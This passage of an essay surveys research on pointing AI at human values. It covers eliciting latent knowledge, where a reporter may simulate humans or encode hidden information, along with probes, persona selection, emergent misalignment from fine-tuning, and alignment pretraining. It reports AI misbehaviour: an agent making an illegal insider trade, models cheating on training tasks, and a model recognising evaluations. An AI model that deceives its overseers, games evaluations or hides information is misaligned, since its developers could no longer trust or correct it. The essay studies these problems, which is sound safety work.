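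User intent is an attractive target because it is much narrower than human values. If the observer asks an AI to help the town's clinic see more patients, the AI needs to know that she wants patients to get treatment and wouldn't want staff to count each patient twice. It doesn't need a theory of the good life, and it can ask her if it isn't sure. Arbital makes a similar case for AIs that carry out limited tasks. Their designers have to convey something like "cure cancer" without harmful side effects, rather than everything that matters, though Arbital still describes this as difficult.

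Such a request can carry many conditions that the user doesn't state. In an example from MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, an AI could try to cure cancer by stealing resources, ruining the environment with robotic laboratories and kidnapping people for experiments. The user didn't intend any of this, but may never have thought of it either. MIRI called operators' intentions "complex, vague, fuzzy" and dependent on context, and expected that AIs would have to learn them. Today's models have learned a good deal about these intentions, so Barnett is right that the learning has gone better than the old examples suggested.

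The difficulty appears when a plan involves something the user has no concept of. Suppose the observer who believes that newspapers print whatever happens asks the AI to improve the town's reputation, and the AI considers adjusting the software that selects stories. She neither intended this nor meant to rule it out. The AI could go by what she would say if it mentioned the software, but her answer may depend on how it explains the matter. It could also go by what she would say once she fully understood, which is a small-scale version of reflection. These two readings of "what the user intends" are also two of the four meanings of "human values".

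Intent is also a latent variable, and an AI that takes "what she intends" to mean "what she will be satisfied with" has the same wrong target as before. For everyday requests, she can usually see the result and complain, so the two rarely differ for long. They can differ greatly in tasks whose results she can't check, and these are the tasks for which people would most want a very capable AI.

Following user intent avoids one part of the problem, combining the values of everyone alive, by leaving it to whoever gives the instructions. One commenter suggested that the short piece of code might end up querying GPT about what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks is good. A user can also intend something harmful, so developers need a further standard for refusing requests, which has to come from one of the broader meanings.

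Yudkowsky didn't want a model's understanding of moral discussion to become a superintelligence's goal. He would have preferred concepts such as corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction from people) and low impact (achieving a task without changing much else). He thought these were missing from the training data because people don't have such values. A commenter replied that people talk about them all the time, and that corrigibility is an elaboration of continuing to do what certain people say. The reply is persuasive about the simple idea but less so about the details of the elaboration, such as whether an AI that may influence what those people say still counts as corrigible.

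### How well the judgements hold up

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports Barnett's second premise for familiar cases. Even the base models that Liga and colleagues tested, which are small enough to run on a single computer, could usually distinguish moral norms from other norms after a few examples. Basic moral understanding now seems to be a by-product of learning to predict text, as Barnett's argument would suggest.

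The third premise has less support. A value function has to assign one value to each outcome, but Khan and colleagues found that responses shifted when they changed only the answer format. This suggests that a model's scores can depend on the wording as well as on the outcome. An AI that maximised those scores could raise its score just by rephrasing its plans.

Newer models are more consistent in their own choices, but Ford and colleagues found in 2026 that models' estimates of how much other people want things are still inconsistent. This inconsistency is a bigger problem for an optimiser than for someone who wants advice. Suppose a model estimates that a person would gain £6 worth of satisfaction from swapping one mug for another, but lose only £4 worth from swapping back. An AI that adds up these estimates could swap the mugs back and forth repeatedly and record a £2 gain for each round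 trip, even though the person would end up with the mug they started with.

Developers could probably fix some of the inconsistency in a model's answers by asking each question in many ways and averaging the results, or by training a separate model to be consistent. But consistency wouldn't show which meaning of "human values" the model had captured, since a perfectly consistent function's answers could still match what people in 1800 said about cotton mills.

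When Barnett asked for something that people can do but models wouldn't be able to do by 2028, Soares proposed a test that comes closer to this question. Developers would train a model only on text from before 1990, or remove everything written by people interested in alignment, and then ask it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares didn't expect the upcoming multimodal models to come up with anything like CEV. He added that the test was only loosely related to the ability that matters, since inventing the idea of indirection is a different skill from knowing what is good.

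A model with an earlier training cutoff would give a more direct test. Researchers could ask a model trained only on text written up to 1800 about child labour, before and after giving it facts about injuries, wages and schooling. A model that had learned only what people said would presumably defend child labour both times. If the model instead reached the reformers' conclusions from the evidence, without their books in its training data, it would have captured something about how people's values change when they learn more.

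## Picking the intended concept out of many correlated features

Separation is the hardest of the four tests of a usable concept to pass with labelled examples, because different concepts imply the same label for most of the examples that people think to label. Suppose a researcher is looking for a language model's concept of what is good for the people an action affects. She collects descriptions of actions, pays raters to label each one good or bad, and searches for a direction in the activations that matches the labels. At least four concepts might match them.

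| Action | Good for those affected | Approved by raters | Sounds kind | Socially expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour drives an ill man to hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A landlord floods a tenant's flat out of spite | No | No | No | No |
| A doctor bluntly tells a patient to stop drinking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A stranger pays off a family's debts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A clinic hands out a trusted remedy that secretly damages the liver | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

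Most descriptions are like those of the neighbour and the landlord, where all four concepts give the same label. Cases like the doctor and the stranger can rule out "sounds kind" and "socially expected", if the researcher thinks to include them. The remedy case is harder, because it is the only one in the table that separates what is good from what raters approve of, and the raters will label it wrongly.

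Many different probes can fit the same labeled examples. If a layer produces 4,000 numbers and the researcher has 100 examples, fitting a linear probe exactly means solving 100 equations with 4,000 unknowns, and the solutions differ along at least 3,900 independent directions. The fitting procedure typically chooses a solution with small weights, but nothing in the examples ensures that this solution tracks the intended concept. High accuracy is also weak evidence that it does. If "good for those affected" and "approved by raters" agree on 99% of cases, a probe that perfectly tracks rater approval will still be 99% accurate as a probe for "good for those affected".

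### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the best-known form of this difficulty. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's prediction model takes the vault camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted video, and the AI searches for actions whose video they would like.

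Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might end with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still on its pedestal, so the video looks fine. But the model could hardly predict that video without representing the screen somewhere, since otherwise it would predict an empty pedestal. The information people need is therefore inside the model.

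To get this information out of the prediction model, the developers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly when people can't tell.

Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator finds what the prediction model represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

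| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a clumsy fake screen | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake screen | Gone | In the room | None, or "in the room" |

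If the developers leave out the perfect screen, both reporters match every label. If they include it, the human simulator matches better, because it makes the same mistake as the people who wrote the labels.

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. That is very close to the pointers problem, but Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose an easier version. They set aside the complexity and incoherence of human values and used the question of whether a diamond is in a room, which has a definite answer. A method that fails on this question is unlikely to work for a concept like happiness.

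### Remedies and their counterexamples

The Center's researchers worked by playing a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other describes a possible world in which the method would produce a bad reporter. Because that world doesn't have to be likely, a method that loses the game might still work on real networks.

Some remedies are meant to produce correct labels for cases that would fool an ordinary observer. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, disguise a theft and label the result correctly because she knows what she did. This rules out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts and checks for every trick a person might devise. Such a reporter would label all her thefts correctly but miss a theft that relied on physics unknown to people.

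AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but training a network may discover useful patterns much more efficiently than any process that explains them to people. People could instead adopt whichever model best predicts the video and use it to label cases, but that model might not contain a diamond at all, which would bring back the ontology mismatch problem.

Both reporters fit the labels, so other remedies penalise something about how the human simulator works. A penalty on complexity might exclude the simulator, because it has to contain a description of how people reason. But that description has a fixed length, while the translation can grow as the AI's model becomes larger and stranger. If simulating a person takes 1,000 lines of code, the penalty favours a translator that takes 300, but it favours the simulator if a later model needs 3,000 lines of translation. Christiano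 and colleagues thought penalising computing time was more promising, because a translator can reuse work the prediction model has already done, while a simulator has to do a person's reasoning afresh. They couldn't show that this advantage would always be large enough.

A more sophisticated penalty favors reporters that need only the early results of the prediction model's computation. The model presumably computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so such a reporter is more likely to be a translator. This can fail if a thief rigs the camera first and then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. The model can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the thief takes it, so the fastest reporter answers "in the room" whether or not the diamond is stolen.

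In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 for 56 of them, including 24 honourable mentions. The winning proposals had survived the counterexamples published up to then, but each winning approach soon had a new counterexample.

One winning proposal was to penalize answers that change suddenly when the world changes little. In a series of thefts, for example, the fake screen might go up in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, until at the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. Little changes in the world between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the human simulator's answer flips from "gone" to "in the room", so the penalty should catch it. To apply the penalty, though, the developers have to measure how much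 the world has changed, and they have only the model's activations to measure it with. If the model stores facts as something like sentences, adding the word "not" changes the activations only slightly, even when it represents a large change in the world.

Several other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI reconstruct the state of the prediction model. This would reward a translator, but it would also reward a reporter that sends the information in code. For example, the reporter could answer questions that nobody can check, such as ones about the far side of the Moon, in a pattern that encodes the information.

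Another proposal is to train a series of prediction models, each slightly more advanced than the last, and adjust the reporter a little each time. The Center thought a similar hope was common among machine-learning researchers, that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because honesty needs only small updates. The proposal could fail if a model acquires a completely new way of predicting. The reporter would then need a new translation from scratch, and simulating a person might be simpler.

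In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The Alignment Research Center later turned to a more basic question, which it called central to its approach: how to formalise the "presumption of independence", the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. The wider aim was to explain why a model makes a prediction. If the camera usually shows a diamond because there is one, developers could flag any plan for which the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. They would then need a definition of "the same reason" instead of a translation. This work was still meeting obstacles in May 2025, when David Matolcsi published a post on estimating low probabilities that LessWrong lists under *eliciting latent knowledge*.

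### Whether noisy labels can help

A year before the diamond example, Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* suggested a more optimistic possibility. He gave a 70% chance that pretraining leaves a network with a simple embedding of human values. If it does, the network could score well in later training on people's judgements by using this embedding. Modelling the raters would score even better, but if the labels are noisy enough, the network may never learn to do so.

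The labels have to be good enough to single out the value concept but too poor to reveal how the raters judge. Wentworth called this range of label quality a window and warned that it might not exist. A reviewer of the post compared the idea to a visitor who shares no language with you pointing at two power outlets. You assume the visitor means power outlets, not places you shouldn't touch with a screwdriver, because the first concept is much more prominent in your mind. The value concept would need to be similarly prominent in the model.

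Some invented numbers show how the window works. Let the value concept and the raters' concept disagree on 1% of cases. A set of 100 examples then contains no disagreement at all with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Let the value concept start as the favourite at 1,024 to 1, and suppose that where the two disagree, the label follows the raters' concept 90% of the time. Under the value concept, such a label has a probability of only 10%, so it shifts the odds ninefold towards the raters' concept. If r labels side with the raters' concept and v with the value concept, the odds in favour of the value concept become

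1,024 × 9^(v − r).

Three labels on the raters' side reduce the odds to 1.4 to 1 in favour of the value concept. A fourth reverses them, to about 6 to 1 in favour of the raters' concept. Since one example in a hundred is a disagreement, collecting four such labels takes about 400 examples. Allowing for the one label in ten that favours the value concept, the odds break even, on average, after 394 examples. More data from the same raters then increases the odds in favour of the wrong concept. After 1,000 examples, with nine of these labels for the raters' concept and one against, the raters' concept leads by about 42,000 to 1.

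The window does exist in this example. Suppose "sounds kind" starts with the same odds as the value concept but differs from both of the others on 20% of cases. After about 20 examples, the value concept is favored over it by 1,024 to 1, so a developer who stopped anywhere between 20 and 300 examples would probably do well.

Noise contributes less to this than Wentworth's description suggests. If the labels follow the raters' concept only 60% of the time everywhere, the odds don't reverse until about 8,500 examples, but the number needed to rule out "sounds kind" also rises, to about 430. Both ends of the window move out by the same factor because noise makes the useful differences between concepts harder to detect, as well as the harmful one. The size of the window depends on the head start and on how rarely the raters' concept differs from the value concept.

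Neither of those is known for a real network, and network training isn't exact Bayesian updating. The raters' concept could even be the one with the head start, as in the earlier example where the wrong goal had the shorter definition, and then there is no window. A language model may also have many concepts of approval, one for each group whose opinions it has read, so one of them is more likely to fit the raters closely.

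*Alignment By Default* adds that developers will probably try several training methods and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. This helps if it finds the window. But it also selects for systems that look good to developers, who make mistakes. Wentworth thought this selection was the most likely way for his scenario to fail.

The obvious alternative is to use cleaner labels. A head start of 1,024 to 1 can outweigh three bad labels that favour the raters' view, however large the dataset is. The tolerable error rate therefore falls as the dataset grows, from 0.75% with 400 examples to 0.00075% with 400,000. Christiano and colleagues reason similarly and estimate that a billion examples might require an error rate of about one in a billion. They suggest penalising the reporter only when people are confident that its answer is wrong, training AI critics to point out how a person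 might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that most affect which reporter training selects. They were fairly hopeful about these measures, provided that training already favours the translator when the labels are perfect.

### What truth probes pick up

Truth is a convenient concept to practise on, because researchers can check the answers. In 2022 Burns and colleagues tried to find a language model's representation of truth without using any labels, which would remove the raters altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer. A linear probe reads the activations for each statement and returns two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻. The search looks for the probe that minimises the average of

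(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Exactly one of the two statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The term with the minimum stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would give a penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for answers of 0.9 and 0.1. Across six models and ten sets of questions, these probes were on average about 4% more accurate than the models' own answers, and they stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged the model to answer wrongly.

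Features other than truth also come in consistent pairs. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that a probe can achieve a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe has zero loss if it returns 1 and 0 for questions that mention a banana, and 0 and 1 for those that don't. When the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to film reviews, the probes often detected the word rather than whether the review was favourable. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, probes could end up reporting her opinion. The researchers concluded that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent. Alice's opinion is a simple analogue of the human simulator's answer, and the method had no way to select the truth over it.

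Probes fitted with correct labels did better in a 2023 experiment by Mallen and colleagues, who trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes fitted on prompts where the models answered truthfully usually still recovered the right answers from prompts that mentioned Bob, even on harder questions. This is encouraging for the diamond, which also requires generalizing from easy cases to hard ones. But the researchers knew every right answer, so they could supply correct labels and check the result.

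### One concept at a time

Most such studies test a probe on only one concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested several at once to see whether they could read and change each one separately. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled every sentence for its tense, voice (active or passive), sentiment and subject area. They could also control how often two concepts occurred together, for instance by adding more sentences that were both positive and about science.

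They compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number will stand for one concept. It is trained without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each number means.

The concepts looked well separated when judged by readout alone. Each probe detected its own concept accurately and did no better than chance on the others. Most of the autoencoders' features responded to a single concept, although reading one concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. Correlations of up to 0.5 in the training data made little difference to the probes. The probes got worse at higher correlations, and above 0.9 they no longer clearly outperformed the autoencoders. One type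 of autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, performed about the same even at a correlation of 1, but it scored well below the probes at low correlations.

These thresholds matter for specifying human values. If two concepts agree on 99% of cases, and "yes" and "no" are equally common, their correlation is 0.98. The probes worked well only at lower correlations, even with perfect labels and concepts as simple as tense.

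Mueller and colleagues then steered the models with the autoencoder feature that best matched each concept. They set the feature to five times its highest normal value and used probes on the final layer to measure how much every concept changed. Their selectivity score is

selectivity = change in the intended concept / total change in the other concepts.

Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the autoencoders. At 0.25, the unintended changes added up to four times the intended one. They were spread over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "about science", so each moved about half as much as the target on average. Some features scored much higher, up to 1.29.

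The researchers also checked whether the features interfered with each other. The effect of steering two at once almost exactly matched the sum of their separate effects, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 (1 would be a perfect match). Two features can therefore each change several concepts even when they don't interact. A developer who found separate features for "good for those affected" and "approved by raters" could not assume that turning up one feature would leave the other concept unchanged.

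The study is limited because the researchers used artificial sentences and two small models, and steered with autoencoder features rather than the probes. Its four concepts are also far simpler than anything people value. This makes the steering result more worrying for values, since tense and sentiment should be much easier to separate than welfare and approval.

### Ways to separate the candidates

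The most direct solution is to label cases on which the candidates disagree. In the example with odds of 42,000 to 1 against the value concept, five cases like the harmful remedy, labelled by someone who knows about the liver damage, would be enough to outweigh a thousand ordinary labels and make the value concept the leading candidate again.

This assumes that someone knows the right answer, and that the cases people can build resemble the ones they can't. A network might fit all the labels by learning the concept "what raters would approve of once told about hidden side effects". This is the reporter that could detect every trick humans know but still missed one that relied on unfamiliar physics. Simulated worlds could supply many more cases with known answers, but the Alignment Research Center doubted that anyone could make them realistic enough. If they aren't, a reporter might translate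 honestly in the simulations and imitate people everywhere else.

Developers could also fit several readouts, using different data, layers or methods, and trust them only when they agree. Suppose each of three readouts misses 10% of perfect fake screens. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same screen one time in a thousand. But if all three have learned to simulate people, they miss the same screens, and adding more readouts doesn't help. The Alignment Research Center notes that selecting for agreement can make matters worse. If human simulators are easier to learn, most readouts will be simulators and will agree with one another. Disagreement is much more informative, because it shows that at least one readout is wrong.

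A researcher could also intervene on the model, increasing the candidate feature for "good for those affected" to see whether the model changes its forecast of how people fare or only its forecast of what they will say. This test assumes that the intervention changes one concept and leaves the rest alone, but interventions on the autoencoder features mostly failed to do this. It also assumes that the feature that detects a concept also controls how the model uses it. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Arad and colleagues that these two sets of features hardly overlap, so they tried a second way of choosing which features to steer.

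Developers might train a reporter so that its answers stay plausible after they edit the prediction model. In the worst case, a reporter could pass this test and still mislead them. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that checks one spot in the model for signs of editing. If it finds any, it treats the edit as an instruction and describes what a person would expect to follow from it. Such a reporter seems unlikely to arise by accident, but training that rewards passing the test would favour it.

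The simplest method is to ask the model. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a research project page on the problem, calls some version of this the most common approach. A developer could ask whether an action is good for the people affected, ask separately whether raters would approve of it, and compare the answers. A model that answers differently about the liver remedy must have some way to tell the two apart. The method assumes that the first answer comes from the model's representation of the people's welfare. It could instead come from a prediction of what a thoughtful person would write. A human simulator, which works this way, would answer both questions fluently, and fine-tuning on ratings rewards answers that raters like.

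These methods are more useful together because they make different assumptions. Suppose a developer has 100,000 unlabelled cases, one readout that seems to track welfare and another that seems to track approval. If the two disagree on 1% of the cases, experts can review those 1,000 instead of sampling from all 100,000. Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar for finding mislabelled examples. The search can help only if one of the readouts does track welfare. If both track versions of the raters' concept, they will agree about the liver remedy, and the experts will never review it.

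## Whether training attaches behaviour to the concept, and whether the link holds

Even if researchers find a language model's concept of what is good for people and separate it from its correlates, the model may not act on it, because a model can represent what people value without having it as a goal. The two main ideas for connecting the concept to the model's behaviour are to do it by hand and to let ordinary training do it as a side effect of rewarding good answers.

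### Rewiring the target

John Wentworth proposed the first idea, "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Suppose an AI chooses its actions by searching for plans that score well against some internal target. Researchers would find the AI's concept of what they want it to pursue and the part of the network that holds its current target, then overwrite the target with the concept. If the AI had been searching for plans that raters would approve of, it would then search for plans that help the distant town.

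This is the final step in *The Plan*, and it requires a lot to be true of the model:

- The model has a concept of the intended thing, or other concepts from which people can build one.
- People can find that concept and tell it apart from proxy concepts.
- The model plans by means of a general search, which works for whatever target it has.
- The target has an identifiable place in the network, where people can change it.
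- The model's other knowledge serves the new target about as well as the old one.
- The concept stays accurate when the search pushes hard on it and when the model learns more.

On the first condition, Wentworth expected that people would have to write the target in the model's own concepts rather than pick it from a list. He guessed that user intent would be easier to express this way than human values. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that a model's concepts of what people care about could exist but be very fuzzy. A commenter on *The Plan* doubted that a model would learn a concept like coherent extrapolated volition unless somebody taught it, and couldn't see how to point a search at the concept even if the model did learn it.

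Rohin Shah objected to the third condition. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and the outcome then depends mostly on which plans it generates. Suppose a model trained to please raters generates ten plans for the town, all about press coverage. If researchers retarget only the final choice, the model will pick whichever of those plans does the town least harm.

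Wentworth replied that a capable search generates its own shortcuts, and that these depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone in a maze can ignore the walls for a moment and favour steps that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit, wherever the exit is. He also pointed to people's ability to pursue varied goals. One colleague's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its shortcuts estimate who is likely to win, so they would be little help to someone who wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible.

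Current language models can take on a new task from a sentence of instructions, so in this respect they are more like the colleague than the chess program. That makes a fairly general search plausible, but it doesn't show that the overall goal has a single location. A model that plans by setting itself subgoals would run many searches. Wentworth would change only the target of the outermost search, so researchers would have to tell that search apart from the others.

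The method also gives little benefit if researchers meet only some of the conditions. Shah preferred methods that still help when people understand only fragments of a network. In a debate between two AIs, for example, one could point out that the other's activations involve pathogens, even if nobody knew how to rewire either AI. Wentworth agreed that his method wasn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. It appeals to him because researchers would set the goal directly, which would completely remove the risk that training produces a different goal from the one it rewards.

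### Choosing a character

In ordinary fine-tuning, developers reward good answers without locating the concept, and hope that this strengthens the right one among those the network already has. An earlier version of this hope was that noisy labels would favour the value concept. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic give a more specific account. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that fine-tuning selects and refines one of them.

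They start from what it takes to predict a story. In one example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The same goes for speeches, interviews and arguments on web forums. A persona is a character that a network learns to simulate in this way. Fine-tuning makes one persona, the Assistant, the default in conversations with users, and its traits then largely explain how the AI behaves.

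If this is right, fine-tuning creates an indirect pointer. Developers reward the answers that a helpful and decent person would give, and the network infers that person's other traits from what it learned about people. The network would need a good concept of a decent person, but not a separate concept of human values that a probe could find.

A strict version of the account treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a network initially assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being an honest, competent programmer, 1.5% to it being careless and 0.5% to it being malicious. These three would write insecure code without being asked in 1%, 30% and 50% of tasks, respectively. After two examples of insecure code, Bayes' rule puts the probabilities at 4% for the honest programmer, 50% for the careless one and 46% for the malicious one. After ten examples, the probability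 of the malicious one is 98%. A malicious programmer would probably give harmful medical advice too, so training on code alone would change the answers to medical questions.

The account also predicts when this shouldn't happen. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three programmers would write it, so the examples wouldn't help identify which one is speaking. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it, and training no longer made the model harmful in other areas. In another experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then used German when told to answer as Pangolin, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

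There is also evidence inside networks. Researchers have found a direction in fine-tuned models that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. But Marks and colleagues point out that researchers may find features from pretraining easier to interpret than features created by fine-tuning, which would make the account look better supported than it is.

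They are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the account explains. In one of their tests, the user flips a coin to choose between a harmless question about dice and a request for help in poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's text, which breaks off just before the result. It chose the side that led to the dice question 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Those preferences may have spread to other characters, or the network may have acquired preferences that belong to no character.

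A more troubling possibility for anyone who relies on the character's values is that the network learns to pursue a goal that none of its personas has. For example, if developers reward an AI for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, but someone who examined each persona separately would find nothing wrong.

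Marks and colleagues expect that much more fine-tuning could weaken the account, because networks can learn to pursue goals without any human examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for results, has produced superhuman chess and Go players this way. But Marks and colleagues also say the account didn't seem to become less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning.

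### Narrow training with broad effects

Some of the best evidence that training acts on general concepts comes from cases where training made models worse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with eight kinds of bad advice, on subjects from health to car maintenance. For each subject, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers about the same subjects had no such effect.

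Reinforcement learning could also cause general misalignment, even though the model receives only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a written example. The researchers suggest that general misalignment must therefore be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

They looked for that representation using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared the features' average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, selected 1,000 of the features whose activity had risen, and steered the model with each. Ten features stood out, and the strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them.

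The feature also worked as an early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, its activity rose with as little as 5% bad examples, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security made 17 to 35% of answers to eight open-ended questions misaligned, compared with less than half a percent after training on good advice. In the largest model, steering with a single feature raised the rate to 62%, higher than any fine-tuning run had. Steering could also lower the rate to about 1% in some misaligned models. Only a fifth of the features the researchers selected by meaning could induce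 misalignment, but randomly chosen features hardly ever did.

Most of these features concern kinds of speaker. Besides the toxic persona, several of the strongest in GPT-4o concern sarcasm, and the open models had others for manipulation and for attempts to make an assistant drop its restrictions. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't simply turn down one variable for "good for people". The results fit the persona account better, but they don't show whether any of the characters has an accurate concept of what people value.

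To find the source of the features, Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activated them, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same material did. One explanation is that the answers are in the Assistant's place and so are evidence about the Assistant, rather than about a villain in a story. The researchers also acknowledge that the phrasing of model-written text may matter.

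The effect is broad, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that it varies between test questions. They also report that a model's activations on those questions before fine-tuning partly predict its answers afterwards. This too suggests that the training builds on distinctions the model had already learned.

The misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. If so few examples can restore aligned behaviour, a small amount of bad training data might also be enough to undo it.

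### Examples of good conduct

If a model's default character comes partly from its pretraining text, developers could improve it by choosing better text. Much of what people have written about AI describes machines that deceive or attack their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such material affects a model's character. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI.

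The researchers wrote 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a difficult situation and offered it two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Some questions were based on articles, and for each of these the researchers had language models write thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. The AIs behaved well in one version of the documents and badly in the other. The documents made up about 1% of the training data. The researchers wrote no documents for a second set of questions, which were based on textbooks.

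| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most material on AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about good conduct | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples therefore worked better than removing bad ones, and the effect extended to questions without matching documents. It also persisted after one round of fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good conduct chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and average scores on seven tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points.

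The result is encouraging, but the test is easy in that each question spells out both actions, and it is usually clear which one a well-behaved AI would choose. A model could learn "AIs in stories like this accept correction" without learning much about why people would want them to. Training on the same documents might not help much in a case like the liver remedy, where the harmful option seems good to everyone who judges it.

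It is also uncertain whether the link holds. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed results from other studies that insert such documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. The effects lasted through reinforcement learning in some studies, but in another they tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason. A further study found weaker effects when a model had to resist active pressure.

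### Whether alignment happens by default

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso takes the optimistic reading of this kind of evidence further. He argues that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining, and that fairly light training then pushes them towards the good. He is "fairly convinced" of this but not certain. He uses "alignment" to mean that models do what their developers intend, which usually includes what users intend.

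Garriga-Alonso's evidence is mostly about how models fail. In a well-known test, an AI trading agent under pressure from its managers made an illegal trade on inside information. He thinks the agent read the managers' hints correctly, since real managers sometimes want a subordinate to break the law without saying so. When the instructions clearly discouraged such trades, the agent almost never made them. He adds that models cheat on their training tasks less than he would have expected, that they usually admit it when asked, and that their written reasoning has never revealed a plan to take over the world. He expects that a mostly aligned model can help supervise the next one.

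The best objection to this evidence is that a model may recognise a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into models' internals, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on its developer's tests for misalignment. The model had become much better at recognising tests, so the score was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Garriga-Alonso's point about written reasoning helps less here than it seems, because a model that knows it is in a test does not need to plan anything.

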